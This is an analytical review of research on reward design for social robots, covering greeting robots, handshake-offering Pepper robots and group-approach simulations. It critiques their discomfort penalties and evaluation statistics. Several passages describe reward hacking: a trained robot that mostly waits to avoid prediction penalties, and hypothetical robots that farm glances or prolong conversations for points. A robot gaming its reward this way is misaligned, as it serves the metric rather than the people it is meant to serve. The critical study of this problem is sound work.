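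Movement has been easier to study, because a robot can measure it at a distance. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 volunteers each walk towards a wheeled robot in a corridor five times and rate their comfort as it passed at 1.4 or 2.8 m/s. Comfort correlated most strongly with the projected time to collision, which is how soon the two would meet if neither changed course. Distance and speed came next. All three correlations were statistically significant but modest, between 0.21 and 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

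The team then built a predictor that used six measures, including these three, to label each pass comfortable or uncomfortable. A simpler rule labelled a pass comfortable if the robot stayed at least 1 m away and uncomfortable otherwise. The last column of the table, calculated from the published results, shows how often a program would be right if it always gave the more common answer.

| Detector | Correct | Correct if it always gave the more common answer |
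|---|---|---|
| Distance of at least 1 m (Jafari and colleagues) | 56.6% | 65.5% |
| Six measures of movement (Jafari and colleagues) | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Eye-tracking (*SensHRPS*) | 67.1% | 64.5% |

By this standard the best detectors are barely better than no detector, and the distance rule is worse. Jafari and colleagues also chose their thresholds by inspecting the passes they later tested on, so the figures would probably be lower for new people.

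Accuracy is a harsh standard for a reward function, however, because even a poor detector can guide a learning robot in the right direction if it flags discomfort more often when people are uneasy. A program that always answers "comfortable" gives the robot nothing to learn from, but the six-measure predictor flagged 32 of the 50 uncomfortable passes (64%) and 31 of the 95 comfortable ones (33%).

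The false alarms still distort the reward. Suppose a designer wants the robot to lose 10 points more for an uncomfortable pass than for a comfortable one. Because the two flagging rates differ by only 31 percentage points, each flag must subtract about 32 points. The robot then loses an average of 20 points on an uncomfortable pass and 10 on a comfortable one. If it can avoid the penalty by staying away from people, the reward function encourages it to do so even when they would be comfortable with it nearby.

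Training can average out random detection errors, but not errors about people whose discomfort never triggers the detector, such as the three whom Mitsunaga and colleagues excluded. The six-measure predictor missed 18 uncomfortable passes. Each volunteer made five passes, so as few as four people could account for all the misses, and a robot trained on those four would learn to treat its behaviour as comfortable for them.

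## A greeting robot in an office entrance

Mitsunaga's robot had half an hour with each person, but a robot greeting people in an office entrance has only a few seconds, and they are often too far away for a camera to read their expressions. Ozaki and colleagues, then at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, built a greeting robot that learned from these brief encounters. Its reward function scored what the passerby did next rather than their facial expression. They described it in March 2019 in *Can Robot Attract Passersby without Causing Discomfort by User-Centered Reinforcement Learning?*, and revised and retitled the paper in January 2020.

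They called their method user-centered Q-learning. It uses the standard learning rule, and the designers made it user-centered through the reward function and starting Q-values they supplied. They hypothesized that the method would raise the robot's chance of serving a passerby and would not make that person uncomfortable.

### Seven states and ten actions

The robot was a Sota, a 28 cm humanoid that stands on a desk. Okafuji's and Song's teams later put the same model in shopping malls. It can turn, gesture, speak and light up its face, but it can't move from its spot. Unlike Satake's robot, which could improve an approach by coming round to the front, the Sota can only choose what to do and when.

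Ozaki and colleagues gave their robot ten actions. One was to wait, and the others ranged from small signals, such as blinking its lights, to calling out a greeting and presenting its service. Software estimated which of seven states applied: nobody in view, or a person walking past, looking at the robot, hesitating, approaching, using the service or leaving.

The state model came from the team's previous study of a robot receptionist, *Decision-Making Prediction for Human-Robot Engagement between Pedestrian and Robot Receptionist* (Ozaki, Ishihara and colleagues, 2018). The team observed how people move from one state to another and used the pattern to predict who would use the robot. They tested the model in a controlled experiment and in a simulation based on field data.

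The team wanted a quieter robot because the 2018 study also found that pedestrians who were not going to talk to the receptionist felt a negative emotion when it greeted them. A method the team proposed prevented this reaction. The 2019 paper reverses the finding, as if greetings bothered people who do want to talk. This is evidently a slip, since the rest of the method follows the original finding.

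A person looking at the robot may have just noticed it or just finished with it, and a single state does not distinguish between these. The team therefore defined the robot's situation by a pair of successive states, so that the robot could treat the two cases differently. Seven states form 49 possible pairs, so with ten actions the robot had up to 490 Q-values to learn instead of 70.

### The reward function, line by line

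After each action, the reward function went through three conditions and added up the results:

- If the robot had done anything other than wait, it applied a term for acting.
- If the passerby had moved into a less comfortable state, it subtracted points.
- If the passerby had moved closer to using the service, it added points.

The second line is the discomfort penalty. The sensors can detect only that a person has gone from looking at the robot to walking on, so the penalty depends on a ranking of the states by comfort. Under that ranking, the change counts as a sign of discomfort, whether the greeting startled the person or their lift had arrived.

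The third line gives the robot points when somebody looks over. People do this far more often than they use the service, so the robot learns faster. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* calls this reward shaping and recommends it for robots whose reward depends on how people respond.

Ozaki and colleagues do not report the size of any of the three terms. An engineer rebuilding the robot would have to choose the sizes, which determine how likely a person must be to want the service before greeting them is worth the risk.

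The sizes of the rewards and penalties also determine whether the robot can gain points without serving anyone. Suppose the robot gained 2 points for progress, lost 1 for retreat and had no penalty for acting. It would gain a net point each time someone glanced at it and then looked away, so with enough training it could learn to attract glances. Making the penalty for retreat equal to the reward for progress would remove almost all of that gain. It is impossible to tell from the published formula whether the office robot had this weakness.

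### What changed in the Q-values

Before the robot learned anything, the designers set its Q-values by hand. In most situations they gave one action a value of 1 and the rest 0, but once somebody was using the service, they gave presenting it a value of 5. These values amount to a script in which the robot waits when nobody is there, greets people who come past and presents its service to anyone who engages with it.

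The paper shows part of the table before and after learning. The numbering of states and actions differs between the paper's lists, algorithm and charts, so the labels below are the most plausible reading.

| State of the passerby over two steps | Action | Q-value before | Q-value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking past both times | Greet | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| Walking past both times | Wait | 0.0 | 1.1 |
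| Nobody in view both times | Greet | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Nobody in view both times | Wait | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Looking at the robot both times | Greet | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Looking at the robot both times | Best other action | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Walking past, then using the service | Present the service | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The most important change, shown in the first two rows, is that the robot started out greeting people who were walking past, but by the end its Q-values predicted that greeting them would lose points and waiting would gain points. Such a reversal can result from very little evidence. At this robot's learning rate of 0.5, two bad encounters can lower a Q-value from 1 to about −1.2, as in the worked example for the learning rule.

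Only 53 of the 170 values printed in Ozaki and colleagues' table had visibly changed after learning, and 38 of those concern moments when nobody was there or someone was only walking past. The robot met these situations constantly but had far less experience of people who hesitated or approached, for whom a well-judged greeting could matter most.

For two situations in which someone was walking past, all ten values had changed, so the robot had tried each of its actions at least once in both. It had therefore greeted people on their way into the office, gestured to them and presented the service to them before learning that they preferred none of these, or at least that its reward function scored it that way.

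The row for people looking at the robot shows the opposite problem. Greeting them still had its starting value of 1.0, which suggests that the robot never tried it during learning. Another action had jumped to 4.0, which could be the result of a single visitor. If that visitor went straight to using the service, which has a value of about 5 in the table, and the robot also received 3 points for the progress, the update would set the action's value to half of 3 + 5, or 4. The robot would then prefer that action because it had worked once.

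The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the missing sizes. When nobody was in view, seven of the nine actions other than waiting ended at −0.5 and one at −0.8. One trial worth −1, counting the reward and the expected value of what came next, gives −0.5, and a second gives −0.75, which rounds to −0.8. Since the expected value of what came next was probably between 0 and 1, the reward for acting in an empty entrance seems to have been between −2 and −1. Nobody was there to become less comfortable or move closer, so that reward can only have come from the first line of the reward function. The estimate relies on rounded values and a guess about how often the robot tried each action, but it suggests that the term for acting was negative.

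### The field test

Ozaki and colleagues ran the robot with its hand-set values for three days (13.7 hours), then let it learn for three days. They tested the result over six more days (26.7 hours). Each encounter with a passerby counted as one episode. Accuracy is the share of episodes in which the robot either greeted someone who went on to use the service or stayed quiet with someone who did not.

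The team published the counts and the two accuracies in this table. The other figures were calculated from those counts for this report.

| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 87 | 122 |
| Greeted, used the service | 11 | 7 |
| Greeted, did not use it (unwanted calls) | 59 | 23 |
| Not greeted, used the service | 0 | 0 |
| Not greeted, did not use it | 17 | 92 |
| Accuracy | 0.322 | 0.811 |
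| Share of non-users who received an unwanted call | 78% | 20% |
| Share of episodes in which someone used the service | 13% | 6% |
| Accuracy of a robot that never greets, with the same people using the service | 0.874 | 0.943 |

The rise in accuracy is far too large to be chance. It comes from a drop in false positives (greetings to people who did not use the service) from about 4.3 an hour to 0.9. The paper's discussion attributes the improvement to fewer false negatives (people who used the service without a greeting), but there were none in either period.

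But service use fell too, and that was half of what the team had hoped to improve. The drop from 13% to 6% of episodes could be chance, since it is based on 18 people. The number of users per hour fell more steeply, from 0.80 to 0.26, and a difference that large would occur only 2% to 3% of the time if the true hourly rate had stayed the same. It is still unclear whether learning caused the drop, because the two periods covered different days and fewer people came by per hour in the second. Many of the same people also probably use an office entrance every morning, and some of them would already have tried the robot and lost interest by the second period.

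Ozaki and colleagues accepted their original hypothesis because accuracy improved. But the robot also served fewer people, so the improvement in accuracy alone doesn't support the hypothesis.

### Greeting less or choosing better

The last row of the table shows that accuracy can't show whether a greeting robot is good at attracting customers. Most passersby don't want the service, so a robot that never spoke would have scored 0.943, against 0.811 for the trained one. That comparison assumes that the seven people who used the service would have done so without a greeting, but nobody in the trial did. If those seven had walked on as well, the silent robot would have scored a perfect 1.0 with no customers, because it would have stayed quiet with 122 people who did not use the service.

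The robot may have learned mostly to greet less often, rather than whom to greet. It greeted 80% of passersby before learning and 25% afterwards. Suppose it had instead picked 30 of the 122 people at random and greeted them as it did at first. At the original success rate, about five of the 30 would have used the service. Counting those five and the 92 people left alone as correct gives an accuracy of about 0.79, which is nearly all of the improvement that the team measured.

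Seven of the trained robot's 30 greetings led to someone using the service, slightly more than the five expected from random choice. Precision, the share of greetings that led to use, rose from 16% to 23%. This is consistent with better choices, but with so few users it could easily be luck. The paper's discussion describes the difference in precision as significant, but the published counts support that statement only for accuracy.

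The starting script was also a weak baseline, since it greeted four out of five passersby. Satake's team had shown years earlier that hand-written rules for choosing whom to approach worked better than speaking to whoever was nearest. The 2018 receptionist model already predicted who would use the service. A robot that followed those predictions without learning would have been a fairer comparison, and it could have spared passersby three days of experiments.

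Whether the trained robot was an improvement depends on the penalty for an unwanted call. If a served visitor earns 5 points, the trained robot scores higher per episode than the original script when each unwanted call loses more than about 0.7 points. Above about 1.5 points, the trained robot's total is negative and a silent robot would score higher. The trained robot is therefore the best of the three only if the penalty is between about a seventh and three-tenths of the reward for a served visitor. This calculation assumes that learning caused the whole difference between the two periods and that nobody would use a silent robot. An owner could reasonably choose a penalty in that range, but we can't tell from the trial what a passerby would choose.

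### Discomfort inferred from non-use

According to the abstract of the first version, the robot got people's attention without causing them discomfort (p < 0.01). That figure concerns accuracy, which depends on who received a greeting and who used the service. Nobody asked the passersby how they felt, so the only link to discomfort is the earlier finding that greetings bother people who aren't going to talk.

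That finding makes the inference reasonable, although it does not measure how many people a greeting bothers or how strongly. Greeting a non-user who smiled at the robot and hurried on to a meeting counts as an unwanted call, as does greeting one who was startled. If a visitor felt cornered and used the service out of politeness, the greeting counts as a success.

Still, the trained robot probably bothered fewer people. The share of non-users it greeted fell by nearly three-quarters, so discomfort would have stayed the same only if the people it still greeted were almost four times as likely to mind as those it greeted at first. That seems unlikely, but the team could have checked by stopping a few dozen people from each period and asking them. The team already knew about this question, because the 2018 study had measured what it called a mental effect.

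The reward function and the test both rely on the assumption that a person who leaves was unhappy. Training penalised moves into a less comfortable state, and the test counted greetings to people who did not use the service. If that assumption is wrong for some people, the robot learns the wrong behaviour from them and the test then counts that behaviour as correct.

### Why the team kept it simple

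Ozaki and colleagues chose Q-learning because it is simple and lets people explain the robot's decisions. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* found Q-learning and its variants to be the most widely used reinforcement learning method in the field. The survey also notes that storing values in an explicit table only suits small problems, and that larger ones need a neural network or some other way to estimate values that are not in the table.

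The table is useful for a robot in a public place because engineers can trace the robot's decisions. If an office worker complains about a greeting, an engineer can look up the situation and see that greeting had a value of 1.0 and waiting had a value of 0.0. The engineer can also see which values have never changed from their starting point, which reveals the gaps described above. A neural network might have used the data better by applying what it learned about one situation to similar ones, but its decisions would have been much harder to trace.

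Only the learning is simple. Before the robot could start, the designers had to define seven states, rank them by comfort, and choose the sizes of three reward terms and the starting Q-values. Ozaki and colleagues based the reward function on other studies and acknowledged that it is hard to create one for each new case. They wanted an easier way to design both the reward function and the Q-values, and listed a general method for creating reward functions as future work.

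They also acknowledge that their data came from a biased population and that the method needs testing elsewhere. Office workers know where they are going and pass the same desk every day, so Q-values learned from them could be badly wrong for tourists in a station. Relearning the values would mean another period of trying out actions on strangers. To save time, they suggest distributed reinforcement learning, in which several machines learn in parallel.

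They also list as a limitation that the robot treated every passerby as walking alone. Sakaguchi, Okafuji and colleagues (2022), in *An Estimation Framework for Passerby Engagement Interacting with Social Robots*, give an example of what this can miss. They recorded 124 people in a mall who stayed for more than 30 seconds in front of two Sota robots that were talking to each other. Parents often wandered around, ignoring the robots, while they waited for their children to get bored. A robot that judged each person separately could take a waiting parent for someone who was losing interest or wanted to leave.

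Sakaguchi and colleagues call interest in the robot an internal state that nobody can observe directly. Their model starts each person's interest at 1, raises or lowers it at a rate that depends on what the person is doing, and predicts that the person will leave when it reaches 0. Adding other people's actions to the model reduced its average error in predicting how long someone would stay from 64 to 32 seconds on 26 people it had not been trained on. This is good evidence that companions affect how long people stay, but weaker evidence about interest itself, since the parents stayed without being interested.

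### Later trials with the same model of robot

Ozaki moved to the advertising company CyberAgent and helped run the mall trial in which a greeting robot that did not learn stopped 5.7% of pedestrians.

Okafuji and colleagues also had four people with experience of handing out flyers do the robot's job at the same spot. These advertisers stopped between 0.8% and 4.1% of pedestrians, fewer than the robot did. But between 44% and 86% of those who stopped for them listened to the end, compared with 34% for the greeting robot. One explanation is that the advertisers were choosier about whom they addressed, whereas the robot greeted whenever its sensors detected a pedestrian nearby and nobody had stopped yet. The advertisers had also been told not to make people stop by annoying them, for instance by getting in their way. The robot's novelty and limited conversation probably contributed to the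 difference too.

Learning returned in a more recent trial. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, placed Sota beside the floor maps in a mall for 12 days to give directions, and recorded more than 1,400 encounters. The robot learned how to talk to people, choosing between slow, normal and fast speech and between concise and detailed answers. That made six combinations, and the team trained it separately with three reward functions. Each gave 1 point for a success and 0 for a failure:

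- The visitor rated the conversation at least 6 out of 7 on a tablet.
- The conversation ended with a farewell or thanks.
- The visitor spoke at least twice, with a reply from the robot in between.

The learning method, Thompson sampling, is even simpler than Q-learning because it ignores states. The program counts the successes and failures of each combination. Before each conversation, it uses those counts to draw a plausible success rate for every combination, and the robot uses the combination with the highest draw. A combination with 3 successes in 5 tries has the same average as one with 30 in 50, but its draws vary more. It therefore has a better chance of getting an unusually high draw and being tried again.

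The robot learned different speaking styles under the three reward functions. With visitor ratings as the reward, it settled on a normal speed and gave detailed answers in half of all conversations, although concise answers had a higher success rate by the end, at 63%. With farewells as the reward, it most often spoke at normal speed and gave concise answers. With the two-turn reward, it mostly spoke either slowly and concisely or fast and in detail.

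Fast, detailed speech had the highest success rate under the two-turn reward, at 70 of 117 conversations. Under the farewell reward, it failed in all five initial tries, and the program used it only three more times in the next 450 conversations. Song and colleagues suggest that long answers open new topics and so prevent a clean ending. Keeping people talking in this way would also explain the high success rate under the two-turn reward.

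Some of the other differences may be due to chance. Under the farewell reward, the four combinations the robot regularly used succeeded between 33% and 39% of the time, rates too close for the highest to mean much. Song and colleagues also trained the robot only once with each reward function, so a second run might have produced a different result.

Still, the trial supports the main worry about the office robot's missing reward sizes. The robot, its six options and the learning method stayed the same, but the robot spoke differently when the definition of success changed. The team set the cut-off for ratings at 6 because visitors in its earlier studies had rated generously, and most conversations would have counted as successes if a 5 were enough. So even when the reward came from asking people, the designers had to decide how satisfied a visitor had to be for a conversation to count as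 a success.

The other two rewards required more human work than the office robot's. Three of the researchers watched each conversation live on video, pressed a button for success or failure, and sent the majority verdict to the robot. Ozaki's robot calculated its own reward from its sensors, so it can run all day, but nobody is there to notice when a person walks off because their lift has arrived.

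None of the three rewards included a discomfort penalty. The ratings came only from people who had just finished a conversation, so a passerby who disliked the greeting and kept walking gave no rating. Under the two-turn reward, that passerby counted as a failure, but so did a visitor who asked where the toilets were, got a clear answer and left.

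## A robot that offered handshakes, and how large the penalty should be

Ozaki's team did not publish the sizes of its rewards and penalties, but Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues at Osaka University did. They also trained the same robot with penalties of different sizes to see which one people preferred. *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the work, first presented in 2016, in which a Pepper robot learned to greet people in a cafeteria, a department reception and several common rooms. The robot learned through deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with large neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* calls this one of the pioneering uses of the method in social robotics.

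### Four actions and a touch sensor

Pepper could wait, look towards a person, wave and say hello, or hold out its right hand for a few seconds. A touch sensor hidden under a woollen glove registered whether anyone took the hand. The reward function was short:

- 1 point for a handshake
- −0.1 for an offer that nobody took up
- 0 for waiting, looking or waving.

The robot could still learn to wave, because a Q-value includes later rewards. Suppose someone across the room has a 5% chance of taking the hand now, and a 30% chance one step after a wave. Ignoring anything after the offer, offering now is worth 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ −0.05, while waving first is worth 0.99 × (0.3 − 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.23 at the team's discount factor of 0.99.

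Pepper's state was its last eight greyscale images and last eight depth images, covering a little under a second, rather than a predefined list of passerby states. Each set of eight contains more than 300,000 pixel values, far too many for a table of Q-values. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the images and outputs one Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network to move the Q-value of the action just taken towards the same target as in ordinary Q-learning. Pepper had one network for greyscale and one for depth, and chose the action with the highest average Q-value across the two after rescaling.

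In the published examples, the trained robot waited when a person was working on a laptop, carrying things or walking away. It had learned this from the touch sensor alone. A designer today could get similar judgements from a model trained elsewhere. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, 2025) proposes that a café robot watch for a glance or an approach and then have a vision-language model interpret the video.

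### Two weeks of mostly random greetings

The robot spent about four hours a day in public for 14 days, and its networks trained after each session. The robot took 13,938 steps, but it could take many of them with one visitor, and the papers do not report how many people it met.

The robot chose its actions at random in most of those steps. It began by choosing every action at random, and the random share was supposed to fall to 10% over 28,000 steps. Slow internet connections limited the robot to half that many steps, so on the last day it was still acting at random about 55% of the time. Over the two weeks, it made roughly 2,700 random handshake offers, some to people who were busy and some presumably when nobody was there.

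In a later paper, *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2018), the team reported that people accepted 17% of the handshakes offered by a robot acting at random and 48% of those offered by the trained robot. Each figure comes from about two hours in a public place at lunchtime.

### Three volunteers and 560 scenes

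Three volunteers judged the robot's choices in 560 scenes that the networks had not trained on. For each scene, they saw eight greyscale images and the robot's chosen action, and decided whether the action was right. If most of them thought it was wrong, they agreed on a better one.

The volunteers approved the robot's choice in 90.7% of scenes, which is a good result. Qureshi and colleagues report a higher accuracy, 95.3%, because they count each scene as four separate yes-or-no questions, one per action, so a wrong choice still gets two of the four right. A robot choosing at random would score about 62% on this measure.

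But the procedure favours the robot, because several actions can be acceptable in one scene and the volunteers suggested an alternative only after rejecting the robot's choice. Error rates published in 2018 for the same model imply that the robot offered its hand in about 65% of the scenes, and that the volunteers approved about 95% of those offers. The volunteers were judging pictures of other people being offered a hand, and those people gave no opinion.

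### Five penalties

The team then trained five models that differed only in the penalty for a failed offer: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. With no penalty, the robot kept trying to shake hands. With a penalty of 1, it rarely offered its hand. The volunteers approved a larger share of choices from the model with a penalty of 0.1 than from any other. The papers show the scores only as a graph.

The greeting threshold from the one-step example explains the pattern. A handshake earns 1 point, so with a penalty of c, making an offer raises the expected reward when the chance of acceptance is above c / (1 + c). The last two columns use the acceptance rates from the lunchtime trials.

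| Penalty for a failed offer | Chance of acceptance above which an offer pays | Average points per offer, robot acting at random (17% accepted) | Average points per offer, trained robot (48% accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 33% | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.66 | −0.04 |

With no penalty, an offer can't lose points, so the robot has no reason to hold back even when almost everyone would refuse. With a penalty of 0.1, it should hold back only when fewer than one person in 11 would accept, which rules out little besides empty rooms and people walking away. At 0.2, offering at random breaks even. At 1, even the trained robot's offers would lose points on average, and to gain points it would have to find people more likely than not to accept.

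Qureshi and colleagues call the robot with no penalty "amiable" and the reluctant one "rude", but someone trying to eat lunch in the cafeteria might find the robot with no penalty ruder. The volunteers' preference for a penalty of 0.1 may also reflect their readiness to approve of handshakes. They accepted a handshake as the right action in about 62% of scenes, which the team had collected with a robot acting at random, whereas people in the lunchtime trial accepted only 17% of random offers. The comparison is rough because the scenes and the trial come from different occasions. Still, if the people being greeted had done the judging, they might have preferred a higher penalty.

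Choosing a penalty by asking people about the resulting behaviour is a better method than most designers of greeting robots have used. The evidence is limited, though, because the team trained only one model per penalty, and training on so little data can be erratic. When Belo, Azevedo and colleagues (2022) repeated the 14-session schedule in a simulator for *Deep Q-network for social robotics using emotional social signals*, the robot's total reward never settled. Part of the difference in results between the penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 could therefore be luck.

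*Show, Attend and Interact* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2017) repeated the test with a different network, and the volunteers again preferred 0.1. That makes a fluke less likely, although the second test used recordings from the same 14 days and judged them the same way.

### What 0.1 depends on

If a handshake earned 10 points instead of 1, a penalty of 0.1 would lower the threshold from 9% to 1%, and the robot would behave almost as if there were no penalty. A designer who copies the penalty of 0.1 must therefore also copy the reward of 1.

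Even then, the effect of the penalty depends on how often people accept. *Show, Attend and Interact* kept the reward function and added a mechanism that turned the robot towards the part of the image its network was relying on. People then took its hand 74% of the time, compared with 48% for the earlier robot. The volunteers, who could not see where the robot was facing, approved the two robots' choices equally often. With a penalty of 1, the earlier robot would lose an average of 0.04 points per offer and the newer one would gain 0.48.

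The timing of the offer can matter even more. *State-Transition Modeling of Human–Robot Interaction for Easy Crowdsourced Robot Control* (Iwasaki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2020) describes a Pepper in a Kyoto spice shop that asked customers to shake hands after a conversation had begun. Of 128 groups, 117 responded (91%). At that rate, an average offer would have a positive expected reward with any penalty below 10.6, whereas the limit for a robot offering at random is about 0.2. The penalty of 1 that made the other Pepper offer handshakes less often would therefore have had little effect on the one in the shop.

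Iwasaki and colleagues used thresholds set by hand instead of a reward function. Their robot estimated the chance that a customer would respond from cues such as eye contact, distance and laughter. Below 0.33 it did nothing, between 0.33 and 0.66 it said "Hey", and above 0.66 it said hello or asked for a handshake. In a reward function that gives 1 point for a response, a threshold of 0.66 corresponds to a penalty of about 1.9, or 19 times the one Qureshi's volunteers preferred. In the shop, 77% of the groups the robot greeted this way responded, compared with 52% when an experimenter chose the moment. But the robot's caution also meant that 31 of 73 groups left before it greeted them.

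Customs also affect whether people accept a handshake. Hussain and colleagues' robot offers to shake hands with visitors from the United States, Germany and Brazil, but bows to visitors from Japan and nods to those from France. These rules are untested, but refusing a handshake could easily mean something different in Osaka than in Chicago.

Belo and colleagues changed the rewards when they trained a similar robot in a simulator. A failed handshake lost 0.2 points and a failed wave 0.1, and the robot lost 1 point if an episode ended without a handshake. On its own, the 0.2 penalty raises the threshold for offering a hand to a 17% chance of success. But on the last step of an episode, a handshake earns 1 point and also avoids losing 1, which brings the threshold back down to 9%. Doubling the penalty therefore has no effect on the last step, when the robot has the strongest reason to offer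 a hand.

The designers chose the penalties and also wrote the probability tables that determined how the simulated people responded, including a 90% chance that a happy person would respond to a wave. Thirteen human referees later judged the trained robot's choices in 100 scenes, and its waves did worst. The robot had learned to wave at people who were far away with their backs turned.

### What a touch on the hand leaves out

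The −0.1 penalty for a failed handshake offer only partly reflects discomfort, because the robot receives the same penalty for making an offer to an empty room as for making one that causes someone to step back. In one of the team's examples of a failed offer, the person was photographing the robot, which suggests interest rather than annoyance.

People often refuse a robot's offer for reasons unrelated to how the robot behaved. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a small robot on a university campus in New Zealand called out to passersby and offered them a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it. When the researchers asked people to explain their decisions, 11 of those who had met the robot said they weren't hungry, while 35 expressed some suspicion, for instance that the cookie might be poisoned. A penalty for refusals would be the same whether a person was suspicious or just not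 hungry.

Acceptance is just as ambiguous. Six people who met the cookie robot gave reasons classed as etiquette, which included accepting to be polite. Iwasaki and colleagues suggest that some shoppers answered their robot because it seemed to have noticed them and they would have felt guilty ignoring it. If so, the robot's good timing may have raised the response rate partly by making people uncomfortable about refusing.

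Pepper's sensor also registered the touch before the greeting was over. The robot then closed its hand on whatever had touched it, which Qureshi and colleagues call "hopefully the person's hand". If the grip startled someone, the robot had already earned its point.

The reward function also gave a full point for every handshake, including a second one with the same person. The robot's state covered less than a second, so it had no record of whose hand it had just shaken. If the person stayed where they were, the robot held out its hand again. After a few seconds, people stopped responding. The team blames the low acceptance rates partly on these repeated offers and proposes giving the robot a memory. Belo and colleagues instead ended each episode at the first handshake. They also gave no points for a successful wave, to keep the robot from waving repeatedly for reward.

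### Rewarding correct predictions

Qureshi and colleagues replaced the handshake reward in their 2018 paper. They argued that handshakes are too rare to learn from quickly, and that socially acceptable behaviour is too varied to express as a reward. A second network predicted whether a handshake, eye contact or a smile would follow each action. The robot received 1 point if all three predictions were right, −0.1 if all three were wrong, and 0 otherwise. The team trained the robot on the recordings from the original 14 days.

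The new reward function has no discomfort penalty. As published, it gives the robot a full point for offering its hand to someone who ignores it, if the robot predicted being ignored. The team hoped that a robot that could predict people's responses would also behave acceptably.

People accepted 51% of the handshakes offered by the robot trained on predictions and 48% of those offered by the robot trained on handshakes, a difference that could easily be chance. The volunteers approved 96.8% of the prediction-trained robot's choices and 94.8% of the handshake-trained robot's. That 2-point gap is smaller than the 4.1-point gap between the two papers' results for the handshake-trained robot, which scored 90.7% in the first paper. The volunteers also judged the two robots by different standards. On the same scenes, they considered a handshake the right action about 62% of the time when judging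 the handshake-trained robot, and about 40% of the time when judging the prediction-trained robot, which offered its hand less often.

The team tested the same five penalties again, this time for getting all three predictions wrong, and 0.1 again did best. Because the penalty now applied to a different event, the matching result can't show that 0.1 is the right penalty for an unwanted handshake.

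With high penalties, the robot mostly waited and hardly ever waved or offered its hand. Qureshi and colleagues say that it "hacked" the reward function. They explain that waving and offering a hand change what people do, which makes their responses harder to predict. The software also counted a handshake only if the robot had held out its hand, so a robot that waited could avoid the penalty by correctly predicting at least that there would be no handshake.

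The published results do not quite fit the formula. The second network got all three predictions right in 88.9% of test cases. At that rate, the robot should earn more than 500 points over 600 steps, but in the lunchtime trial the trained robot earned 66 points and the robot acting at random earned 17. Either the predictions were much worse in that setting, or the program gave points under stricter conditions than the paper describes.

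## A robot that joins two people in conversation

Qureshi's Pepper learned by making thousands of random moves in front of real people. In *Learning Socially Appropriate Robot Approaching Behavior Toward Groups using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained the same model of robot in a simulator, partly because people have little tolerance for random behaviour. Their robot had to approach two people who were already talking and take a place beside them. The reward function subtracted points for discomfort when the robot's arrival made them move.

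### The space between people who are talking

People who stand and talk tend to position themselves around an empty space. The researcher Adam Kendon called this arrangement an F-formation and defined it by the members' "equal, direct, and exclusive access" to the space between them. *F-Formation Detection* (Setti, Russell and colleagues, 2015) describes its three parts. The o-space is the empty middle, which everyone faces. The p-space is the belt around it where the members stand. The r-space is the area beyond, which the members watch and where newcomers appear. Two people may stand face to face, at a right angle or side by side, while larger groups often form a circle.

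To join a group, a robot needs a spot in the p-space, and the members may have to move to make room. Joining is therefore a different task from moving past a group. Kabir and Mysorewala list navigation systems that are penalized for intruding into a group's space or breaking the group up, but a designer can't copy that penalty unchanged for a robot that has to enter that space.

### Three forces

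Gao and colleagues used a social force model, in which imaginary forces push and pull people according to who is nearby. Their version came from Pedica (2008), in *Social perception and steering for online avatars*, which aimed to make characters in virtual worlds react to one another without the user steering every step. Each of its three forces works within a different one of Hall's zones:

- **Repulsion** pushes a person away from anyone inside their personal space. Its strength is the square of how far the nearest person has intruded. With a personal space of 1.2 m, the strength is 0.25 when that person is 0.7 m away and 1 when they are 0.2 m away.
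- **Equality** keeps the members about equally far from the group's midpoint. If the average distance is 1 m, someone at 1.5 m gets a pull inwards of 0.5, and someone at 0.8 m gets a push outwards of 0.2.
- **Cohesion** pulls a person towards the centre of the conversation until they reach the edge of the o-space. The pull is weaker when several others are already close by.

The model also turns people to face the group. When a newcomer arrives, the forces on everyone change, and the simulated people move until the forces balance again.

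In *Can I join you?*, Zhang, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2026) point out that the repulsion formula can push a robot towards the neighbour it should avoid, because it adds up the positions of everyone nearby before choosing a direction. In their example, a robot has one neighbour 0.2 m in front and three 1 m behind. The sum points backwards, so the force drives the robot forwards, into the closest neighbour. With a personal space of 1.2 m, one neighbour behind is enough to produce the same result, so this could happen to a robot that got between two people.

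### Five terms and seven weights

The simulated room had four walls, two people and a robot that started outside their conversation. The reward function had five terms:

- R₁ rewards the robot for following the forces. For each small movement, it multiplies the force on the robot by the distance moved in the direction of that force. Moving against the force loses points.
- R₂ depends on how the force on the robot changes over time.
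- R₃ subtracts points for every moment that passes.
- R₄ is a bonus for reaching the group within the time limit.
- R₅ is the discomfort penalty. It applies the R₁ calculation to the movements of the simulated people and subtracts the result.

If the people stay still, a robot can't increase its total R₁ by backing away along the same path and approaching again, because it loses on the way out what it gained on the way in. The office robot's reward for progress may have lacked this safeguard. R₁ also includes repulsion, so the robot has some reason to respect personal space even without R₅.

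The published formula for R₂ may be missing a minus sign. Gao and colleagues describe R₂ as a way to stop the energy in the force field from increasing, but the formula rewards the robot whenever the force on it is steady or growing, which seems to be the opposite. Under the formula as published, a robot that stood still near two motionless people would keep receiving R₂, and only a large enough time penalty would get it moving.

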